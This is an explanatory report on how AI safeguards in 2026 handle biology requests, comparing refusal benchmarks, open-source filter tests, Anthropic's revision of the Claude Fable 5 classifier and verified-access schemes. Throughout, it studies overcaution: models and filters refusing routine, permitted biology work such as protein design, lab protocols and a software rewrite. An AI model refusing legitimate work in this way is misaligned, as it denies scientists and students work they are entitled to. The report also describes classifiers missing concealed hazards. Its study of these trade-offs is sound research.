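BioTIER has the most reassuring results. Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers on its prompts. A public model should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. Each prompt was a single message with no files, tools or earlier conversation, and every model received it ten times.

Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, and SecureBio calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode". But that conclusion weights all models equally, including ones as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which few people would now choose for laboratory advice. Many of the models that scored best on benign prompts also refuse very few prompts of any kind.

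| Model and month of test | Restricted prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, April | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20, May | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 67.2% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, May | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

Eight models, all from Anthropic, refused more than 90% of the restricted prompts, and none of the eight answered more than about 89% of the benign ones. Over-refusal was rare across the whole panel, but all of the strictest models did it. Even the strictest model, Sonnet 4.6, failed to catch some dangerous requests, answering half of the 12 prompts in one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety.

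The published breakdown by theme shows which benign prompts the two lowest-scoring models usually refused, meaning in at least seven of the ten runs.

| Model | Refused, of 60 harmless questions near the boundary | Refused, of 84 plainly benign questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

Marshall and colleagues conclude that these models are too strict on questions of borderline risk but not restrictive about biology in general. Most of the refusals fit that description. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused about one in eight questions that did not involve borderline risk, including three of the six on protein engineering and two of the six on structural biology.

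BioTIER provides very little evidence about how often models refuse a protocol for an overnight culture of harmless bacteria. Its theme on non-pathogenic microbes has only six prompts. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused one and Opus 4.7 refused none. One refusal in six is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 3% to 56%. The theme covers the physiology, metabolism, genetics and ecology of microbes, so it may not include a culture protocol.

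The benign prompts are also shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, mainly because the questions near the boundary ask for general knowledge. A filter that flagged prompts just for containing practical detail could score well on both halves of BioTIER and still block a benign protocol that gives a temperature and an incubation time.

Developers seem to differ in how their models treat practical and conceptual questions. Marshall and colleagues compared the models' patterns of refusal across all 542 prompts. The largest difference was how often each model refused, which accounted for 61% of the variation. The next largest accounted for 10% and was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A benign set made up mostly of conceptual questions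 therefore probably makes Claude look worse, relative to its competitors, than a set of laboratory protocols would.

Repeat tests on four models in July suggest that catching more restricted requests need not mean blocking more benign ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts moved by no more than about 2 percentage points. Refusals of restricted prompts fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and their benign scores also barely moved. For these three models, the benign prompts are apparently so different from restricted ones that even a large change in strictness doesn't affect them. Gemini's result may not extend to benign questions that are harder to tell apart from restricted ones.

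SecureBio also runs a public refusal tracker, which it plans to update as developers release new models. The newest scores in the paper are from 2 July 2026, and the 52 models it covers do not include Claude Fable 5.

### Research tasks run by agents

BioSecBench-Refusal tests agents on whole pieces of work. Agents are models running inside software that lets them open files, use tools and take several steps. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the agent receives the structure of a cobra toxin and has to design small proteins that would bind to the toxin, much as researchers do when they develop antivenoms.

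Wintermute and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with an agent program. Four Claude models and two OpenAI models each ran in two programs, while two Google models and two xAI models each ran in one. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. In most configurations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine attempts and the model refused 4%.

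Some of those blocks may have been intended, since Wintermute and colleagues do not describe the routine tasks as perfectly safe. But they point out that the methods come from the scientific literature, so a system that refuses them applies a stricter standard than the journals did.

With 61 tasks, the rates are only approximate. If the three attempts at a task usually end the same way, a 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 44% runs from about 32% to 56%. The choice of tasks probably adds more uncertainty than their small number does. Wintermute and colleagues have made only two example tasks public, one of each kind, and restrict access to the rest for security. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the routine tasks are typical of biologists' work.

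Eight of the benchmark's 16 authors work at American Wetware or LatchBio, two commercial biology companies with an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as saying that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "is one of frustration". People with that experience may choose tasks they expect filters to block, but they also know better than most which tasks a working biologist needs done.

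*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), discusses coding agents that run biological software. Its interviews also suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial use of these tools, though interviews cannot establish a rate.

### Whether filters react to wording

Configurations that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones. Across the 16 configurations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues write that this points to "a single underlying trigger: surface text". On this view, the filters react to words such as "pathogen" and hardly at all to the underlying biology.

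The correlation alone does not support that claim. If three developers ignored wording and blocked a random 10%, 40% and 70% of all biology requests, each would block about the same share of routine and hazardous tasks, and the correlation would be almost perfect. Developers with excellent classifiers would also produce a positive correlation if they chose different thresholds. The correlation of 0.91 shows only that configurations that were strict on one set were also strict on the other.

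The 16 configurations also provide fewer than 16 independent data points, because half of them use Claude models and six of the ten models appear twice.

Comparing the two kinds of task within each configuration gives better evidence, and nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Uniform strictness would have led to equal refusal rates, and a filter that correctly identified hazardous biology would have refused the hazardous tasks more often. Something more common in the routine tasks must therefore have triggered the filters.

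Wording may explain the gap between the two refusal rates, since the routine tasks are full of alarming terms and the danger in the hazardous ones is hidden in the attached data. But the effect of wording is hard to separate from that of topic. A routine task that mentions immune evasion probably involves it, and a company may intend to restrict that topic. The gap also widened from BSL-1 to BSL-3 tasks, which could be because the names of dangerous organisms triggered the filters or because the companies had deliberately set stricter rules for those organisms.

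A test can separate these explanations only by changing one feature and holding the others fixed. RefusalBench varies the target of a protein-design task and keeps the task itself the same. The target strongly affected refusals by the four Claude models that Weidener and colleagues tested. They refused 43.8% of prompts about ordinary human proteins, 93.1% of those about proteins from more dangerous organisms, and 100% of those about toxins or proteins from tightly controlled organisms.

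Claude's filter must have responded to the kind of task as well as to dangerous names, because refusal rates differed between tasks involving equally dangerous organisms. For ordinary human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 25.0% of requests to plan a protocol, and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For targets from the middle group, they refused every design, protocol and structure-prediction prompt but only 35.0% of requests to write analysis code.

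Other models showed different refusal patterns. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the coding prompts across all targets and 57% of the structure-prediction prompts, the reverse of Claude's pattern. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused more than 90% of prompts whatever the target, which suggests general strictness. Grok 4.20's refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 54.0% to 81.7% as the targets became more dangerous. A single trigger common to all developers' models cannot explain these differences.

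Weidener and colleagues think Claude's pattern reflects a policy about how directly someone could use the answer to cause harm. They acknowledge that they did not test paraphrases or remove individual keywords, so they cannot fully rule out that Claude is responding to keywords. Wording such as "design an enzyme" could itself be a trigger. Their prompts are all about proteins, and they work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company with its own interest in the subject.

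RefusalBench also shows a model becoming stricter with no measurable benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, but both refused every prompt with the most dangerous targets, so the later model had no room to improve on those. Weidener and colleagues' public leaderboard lists a rate of 57% for Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, but they had replaced two of the three grading models by then, which could explain part of the drop.

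### Filters tested on their own

When a commercial service blocks a request, outsiders usually cannot tell which component triggered the block or what in the request set it off. Open-source filters can be run separately, and LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six of them in August 2026. LatchBio took 40 routine and 33 hazardous tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal and pasted the contents of the attached files into the text. It then ran each filter three times on every task and used the majority verdict.

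| Filter | Hazardous tasks caught, of 33 | Routine tasks refused, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) |
| Shieldstral at its strictest setting | 8 (24%) | More than half |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) |

The other two filters, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 14 and 11 of the routine tasks. Llama Guard 4 is the only filter in the table that flagged hazardous tasks at a higher rate than routine ones, and with so few tasks that difference could be due to chance. It was right on 43 of the 73 tasks, while a filter that never flagged anything would have been right on 40, or 55%. LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28%, but the counts in its own breakdown imply 52%.

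Mistral's Shieldstral produces a score, so LatchBio could examine how it ranked the tasks. The area under the curve was 0.41, which means Shieldstral scores a randomly chosen routine task higher than a randomly chosen hazardous one 59% of the time. Its average score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for hazardous ones.

Shieldstral may be ranking these tasks at random, although LatchBio describes the ordering as backwards. With 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks, a rough 95% interval for the area under the ROC curve runs from 0.28 to 0.54, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Either way, no threshold gives users a good balance of errors.

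The tasks that most filters refused had recognisable diseases or hazards in them. Five of the six filters refused each of these:

- a toolkit for engineering the genome of *Salmonella*;
- a gene drive against malaria, which is a genetic change designed to spread through a mosquito population;
- work on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis;
- a study of how a virus that causes meningitis binds to its target.

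Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the filters associate these names with outbreaks and infection because they appear together in the filters' training text.

The multiple sclerosis task is the most telling of these because the disease is not infectious, so concern about dangerous microbes would not explain the refusals. The others are more ambiguous. For example, a gene drive is a well-known dual-use technology that a cautious reviewer might examine even with the word "malaria" removed. LatchBio did not run the same tasks with the names changed or report how many tasks with disease names passed, so its explanation remains a guess.

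The categories that some filters assigned are stronger evidence that they failed to interpret the biology. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 labelled the Ebola diagnostic as code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on routine research and three times on hazardous tasks. It flagged most of the hazardous tasks as code abuse, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. An ordinary request with a DNA sequence attached could trigger the same flag.

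These results are weak evidence about the biology filters that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google use. Most of the six filters tested are general safety filters, and only Llama Guard 4 has built-in rules that mention biological weapons. LatchBio wrote a biosecurity policy for the two that accept custom rules, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, while the other four used their own categories. The test material was also unusual, and when given long stretches of raw DNA sequence, WildGuard sometimes repeated itself or made up sequences instead of giving a verdict. Still, a developer who used one of these filters unchanged to screen biology would have the problem LatchBio describes.

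### Asking the model to judge the task

If filters react to surface features, a model that reasons about the biology might do better. Wintermute and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same tasks but asking them to accept or refuse each one on biosecurity grounds, rather than carry it out, and to give a reason from a fixed list. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one reason matched those that a human reviewer had chosen.

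Detection improved slightly. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% under the ordinary instruction. The larger gain is only about three more of the 46 tasks. Provider filters still caused most refusals, so relatively few tasks reached the models. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary.

The paper gives less prominence to the effect on routine tasks. In one agent program, 60% of them were refused when GPT-5.5 was asked for a judgement. The filter blocked 40%, as before, and the model itself refused another 20%, or one in three of those that got past the filter. Under the ordinary instruction, the model had refused 4%. If the 4% and 20% figures are comparable, asking for a judgement added about ten wrong or debatable refusals on the 61 routine tasks and at most about three correct ones on the hazardous tasks.

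The instruction itself may have caused some of this. It included a warning that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, and a person given that warning would also look harder for problems. The experiment changed both what the model was asked and how much it reasoned, so it cannot separate the two effects.

In LatchBio's filter test, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On hazardous tasks, its reasoning was longer when the verdict was correct, with a median of 343 words compared with 141 when it was wrong. On routine tasks, its reasoning was longer when the verdict was wrong, at 321 words compared with 202. LatchBio suggests that extra reasoning helps the filter find hidden threats but can also lead it to refuse routine tasks. Alternatively, harder tasks may produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, which would explain the routine results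 even if the extra reasoning does no harm.

The filter mistakenly flagged the malaria gene drive task even though it classified the work as defensive. The policy exempts defensive biology only if it gives no meaningful help with making weapons or dual-use pathogens, and the filter classed a specific engineering design as such help. This is a defensible reading of LatchBio's rule, so a clearer rule might have prevented the error more reliably than a better model.

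xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in LatchBio's tests to exceed 50% on both measures. Grok 4.6 is therefore an exception to the pattern of models refusing routine work more often than hidden hazards.

LatchBio reports that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model rather than a filter. The model checked the attached files and what the finished work would produce. It would help to neutralise a toxin, for example, but not to redesign one. A filter that reads only the request would struggle to make distinctions like this.

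Grok 4.6 still failed to complete more than a third of the routine tasks. It made no wrongful refusals on LatchBio's other biology tests, which cover subjects such as drug development and the analysis of gene activity, so its errors were concentrated in dual-use work. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio tested did much worse. xAI may have improved the model's judgement in general or tuned it for tasks like these. Testing it on a new set of tasks would help to show which.

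### Why the tests disagree

BioTIER suggests that over-refusal is unusual, while BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench suggest that it is a daily obstacle. RefusalBench tested several of the same models as BioTIER at about the same time.

| Model | Benign prompts refused in BioTIER | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
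| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |

The choice of prompts greatly affected how often some models refused, but made almost no difference for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 rarely refused benign prompts in either test. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's questions but refused most of the protein design requests. Its safeguards seem to allow explanation and restrict practical design. This fits OpenAI's policy of giving the public general insight on dual-use questions while withholding detailed instructions, so some of the refusals in the 57.9% may be intentional.

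The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are even more demanding. They include data files, take several steps, and were chosen partly because they resemble dual-use research. LatchBio's test runs some of the same tasks through filters that mostly have no rules on biology. Its 55% refusal rate for Llama Guard 4 and BioTIER's rate of under 2% for most models do not really conflict, because the two tests used different software and different material.

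Refusal rates also depend on which models are tested. BioTIER's 52 models include many old, small or lightly protected ones, which lower its typical refusal rate. BioSecBench-Refusal covers ten recent models from four companies, and all four companies put a filter in front of the model.

Another evaluation by SecureBio suggests that refusals depend more on the material than on the organisation doing the testing. While assessing an unreleased model, SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology, although GPT-5.4 had answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's benign prompts. The pathology and molecular biology tests measure expertise and do not use questions from BioTIER's benign set, so the refusals are not a false positive rate. But they show that a model can answer nearly all of one organisation's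 benign questions and still refuse a large share of its technical ones.

Most of the models in these tests would probably have answered a student's general question about bacteria, while a protein engineer using an agent with GPT-5.5 or Claude could expect frequent interruptions. None of the tests reports a refusal rate for the student's actual request, a full protocol for an overnight culture. That request is as harmless as anything in BioTIER, but it involves the sort of practical detail that triggers some filters.

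The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to reconcile. In BioTIER it answered nearly all the benign prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the restricted ones. In RefusalBench it refused almost everything, including all 75 attempts at a separate set of clearly dangerous requests. A stricter policy on protein design than on other biology is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two teams may have used the model through different hosting services, one of which had its own filter, or the safeguards may have changed between the tests in May and June.

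## How Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every biology question, then replaced the classifier in August with a narrower one. The company described in some detail how it made the change but gave only one figure for the result, a fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks.

### A deliberately broad filter

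Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

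That result is a reason to restrict virus design, but not school biology. The filter covered school biology because Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to leave it out. Anthropic later explained that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. With a broad filter, programmers and other users could have the model at once. The narrower classifier arrived 58 days after launch, which is consistent with that estimate.

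Anthropic announced in June that "most" biology and chemistry requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the rerouting the same day. In August the company described the launch filter as blocking "almost all" biology queries.

The original broad biology filter was in public use for about 39 days, less time than these dates suggest. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The model returned with a stricter classifier for hacking, which flagged more routine programming requests, so not every complaint from July concerns the biology filter.

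### What users encountered

Companies that test AI models ran into the filter immediately, because their standard tests include science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which the newsletter The Batch published during the suspension, collects their results. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Vals AI also scored the model on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science exam. Fable 5 got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer, so the filters must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. Yet Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

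Other testers got figures between these extremes. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The mix of subjects probably explains much of the difference. The choice of test questions mattered less for biology alone, because a filter that blocks almost everything will have a high false positive rate on any benign set.

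Work on software that handles biological data could be flagged too. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes giving Fable 5 a detailed plan for the work. The system immediately flagged the plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8, which Patro had already used for similar jobs. The plan was mostly about programming, so the hacking classifier may have flagged it.

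Complaints about everyday questions are harder to attribute. In a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objected that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic later listed both among the areas it wanted to fix.

### The August revision

Anthropic installed the new classifier in its own apps and developer platform on August 6 and published its explanation the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services received it later, so for a while the same question to the same model could pass the classifier in Anthropic's app but be flagged on those services.

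The work took several weeks. As Anthropic describes it, the team:

1. rewrote the classifier's constitution, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses;
2. asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes;
3. developed new training data from the revised rules;
4. retrained the classifier on that data;
5. checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, and allowed more benign requests.

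Starting with the rules made sense because most of the blocks were intentional. If the classifier blocked a question about photosynthesis in June, it was probably doing what Anthropic had trained it to do, and more training on the same rules would have led to the same block.

Anthropic used new rules and new examples to train the classifier to score photosynthesis and virology differently. Raising the threshold would have been faster, but it would only have let through the requests with the lowest scores. If the launch rules treated nearly all biology as restricted, the classifier probably didn't score photosynthesis much lower than virology, so a higher threshold could have let through some of both.

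Anthropic's announcement did not include the revised rules or the experts' names. It gave examples of questions that should now pass more often, such as those about interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and the company's help page also listed drug design. By then, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were still blocked got answers from a newer model.

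The student's overnight culture should now pass as a teaching exercise. But growing *E. coli* in broth is also the first step in much molecular biology research, and Anthropic still sends research questions to a weaker model. A technician asking the same question might therefore be blocked, and without seeing the classifier's rules, an outsider cannot tell whether that would be a mistake or intended.

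### What an 85% fall means

The August figure came from Anthropic's own testing and covers biology-related fallbacks across its products. The main text of the announcement does not give a starting rate, describe the requests tested, or report how many hazards either version missed. The table below uses invented starting rates to show what a relative fall of 85% could mean, and its last column assumes that blocks occur independently.

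| Requests blocked before | Requests blocked after | Chance of at least one block in 20 requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 14% | 95% |
| 40% | 6% | 71% |
| 4% | 0.6% | 11% |

The top row probably best matches what people who asked biology questions experienced. If the launch filter blocked 95% of their benign questions and the reduction applied evenly, the new filter would still block about one in seven.

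The bottom row is closer to what users as a whole would see. At launch, all of Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so the biology safeguards must also have triggered in fewer than 5%. An 85% fall would leave biology fallbacks in fewer than 0.75% of sessions, if they were spread across sessions as before.

Counting fallbacks is also different from counting blocked questions. A conversation stays on Opus after a switch, so one fallback may affect ten later questions that aren't counted. The same flagged request can also be counted more than once, because it stays in the conversation and can trigger another fallback if the user switches back.

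In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, which include blocks on research. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's September announcement of the next version, applies the same figure to a narrower group, "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions".

The difference could be large. Suppose the launch filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on research. An 85% cut in the elementary ones leaves 105. If all 300 research blocks remain, the total falls to 405, a drop of only about 60%. If research stays blocked, the August wording can be right only if research caused at most 15% of the original fallbacks. That is plausible for a general-purpose assistant, especially if biologists had already given up on using Fable 5 for their work.

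Part of the 85% fall may have come from the biology revision making the rules more permissive. For comparison, Anthropic reported that its hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives. It said this was partly because it now allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old rule had blocked intentionally.

The missing figure for how many hazardous requests the classifier catches matters at least as much. Suppose the launch classifier caught 99 of every 100 restricted requests and the new one catches 97. Misses would have tripled, but the new classifier would still "generally" trigger. The retrained classifier could equally miss fewer hazards than the old one. Running both versions on the same labelled requests would show which misses more.

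Outsiders can no longer make that comparison because Anthropic has replaced the launch classifier in its products. They could still repeat Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond to see how much of the 38-point loss remains. This would independently measure the change in false alarms, but only on difficult exam questions, many of them in chemistry.

### Later Claude models

Fable 5.1 kept the narrower biology classifier, and questions about research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus models.

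Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's biology safeguards as "strong" and directs biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same model, except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

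Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a difference in their scores gives some idea of how much Fable's safeguards lower its performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific work, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. However, the 0.7-point gap is well within the test's margin of error, since Anthropic in September put the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model it tested.

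Blocks could also have been common even where the gap is small. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, Opus 5 completed most of the biology tasks that the safeguards stopped, and its correct answers still earned points. The safeguards restrict protein design, and Anthropic gives a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has extended the strict approach to its Opus models. A biologist who chose Opus 5 in the summer to avoid Fable's filter could encounter a similar one in the autumn on its successor, Opus 5.5.

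Gains in capability are a reason not to loosen the classifier further. Mowshowitz quotes the Fable 5.2 system card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its second biology threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. The teams' reports scored no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

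### Corrections with better measurements

When Anthropic improved its prototype weapons classifiers earlier, it published the starting rate and some evidence on missed hazards, but it published neither with the 85% figure for Fable 5.

The improvement between early and final versions of xAI's Grok 4.6 is a closer comparison, because LatchBio tested them on both concealed hazards and routine tasks. However, xAI made these changes during development, while Anthropic was correcting a filter already in public use.

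The repeated BioTIER tests of summer 2026 provide outside evidence of how OpenAI's and Google's models changed. They measured both kinds of error on the same prompts before and after the changes. Under BioTIER's policy, GPT-5.5 became less protective between May and July with almost no benefit to legitimate users, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter with almost no harm to them. The tests cannot show whether either company intended the change.

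## Verified access for biologists and the dispute over strictness

A vaccine team that needs to grow live pathogen gains little from a more accurate public filter, because the rule is meant to deny the public that help. Developers offer such teams verified, or trusted, access, in which they check who is asking and then screen their requests less strictly.

### How identity changes the decision

The applicant first gives the company evidence of their identity, institution and research purpose. If the company approves, it screens their later requests with a more permissive classifier and keeps monitoring how they use the model. Under BioTIER's tiers, a verified virologist would get answers about dual-use methods but still no help with obtaining dangerous pathogens.

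The same request carries a different risk depending on who sends it. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question means harm, compared with one in 100,000 verified virologists. If answering a harmful request is 11,000 times as harmful as blocking a benign one, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful. It should therefore block the question when a member of the public asks it, but answer it for verified virologists.

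This works only if verified accounts are used by the people who were verified. If outsiders as risky as the general public sent one in ten of the requests from verified accounts, the average risk would rise to about 1 in 9,200, and the company should block the question for everyone. Verified users may also get stronger models, which makes each miss more harmful, so even fewer shared or stolen accounts would be tolerable.

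Proof of identity is also weak evidence of intent, as Marshall and colleagues warned when they proposed the tiers. Monitoring has to make up for some of this, but it often finds misuse after the user has read the answer, whereas a filter can block the answer beforehand.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how they protected information. Its current scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work".

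The most capable of these models is Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. As of November 2026, Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations and by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The company is preparing an alternative that would run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. The company mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a drug developer may have to let Anthropic hold confidential research data for 30 days to use the model.

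OpenAI has separate access routes for its general models and its specialised one. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for the general models. An applicant needs a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine and diagnostic development, public health, bioinformatics and supervised scientific education.

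The form also asks about the organisation's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. OpenAI thus depends on each institution to supervise its own staff, and some will do this much better than others.

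The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, is built for biology and drug discovery and began in April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved it for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, according to an update to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI also covers the cost for selected developers and government partners working on pandemic preparedness.

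### Whom verification leaves out

OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so independent researchers cannot apply. A student could get access through a university that applied for supervised teaching, but could not apply alone. A three-person laboratory may struggle to name someone responsible for insider threats or to separate the duties of staff with privileged access, which is one of the application form's examples of a control.

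Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan with a similar bias towards established institutions. Only principal investigators, who lead research groups, and people in equivalent posts can register, and they must work at an academic or nonprofit institution. They can then add the researchers in their laboratories. The subscription does not itself unlock restricted biology. Any researcher can apply separately for usage credits.

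Location can exclude people too. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, whatever a scientist there works on. After the US government's export controls, it restored the earlier Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Neither OpenAI's application page nor Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 gives approval rates or a breakdown of applicants by country or size, so the effect on small laboratories and poorer countries is unknown.

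Verification is the wrong remedy for a student who asks how to grow harmless *E. coli* overnight. BioTIER's policy is that anyone should get an answer to such a question without proving who they are. If a company left its public filter too broad because professionals could get verified access, students would still face the false positives.

### Anthropic's threat report

The hardest cases for both filters and verification come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five instances of people using Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

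The classifiers treated these cases very differently:

- They blocked every request for help with a grant application that could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The text suggested civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.
- They kept a researcher who was planning work on another dangerous virus away from the stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical.
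- They allowed Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a third group of viruses in about an hour. The proposal focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.
- They let two projects on toxins, both framed largely as medical research, proceed mostly unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from building known weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds.

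Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The results can't be generalized to all biologists, because the review covered only institutions that already worried the company.

These cases weaken the argument that scientists are safe users. A researcher with real credentials can plan work that would make a pathogen more dangerous, and a laboratory accident could then cause unintended harm. Even sincere researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Checking each employee's identity and motives would have revealed little wrong.

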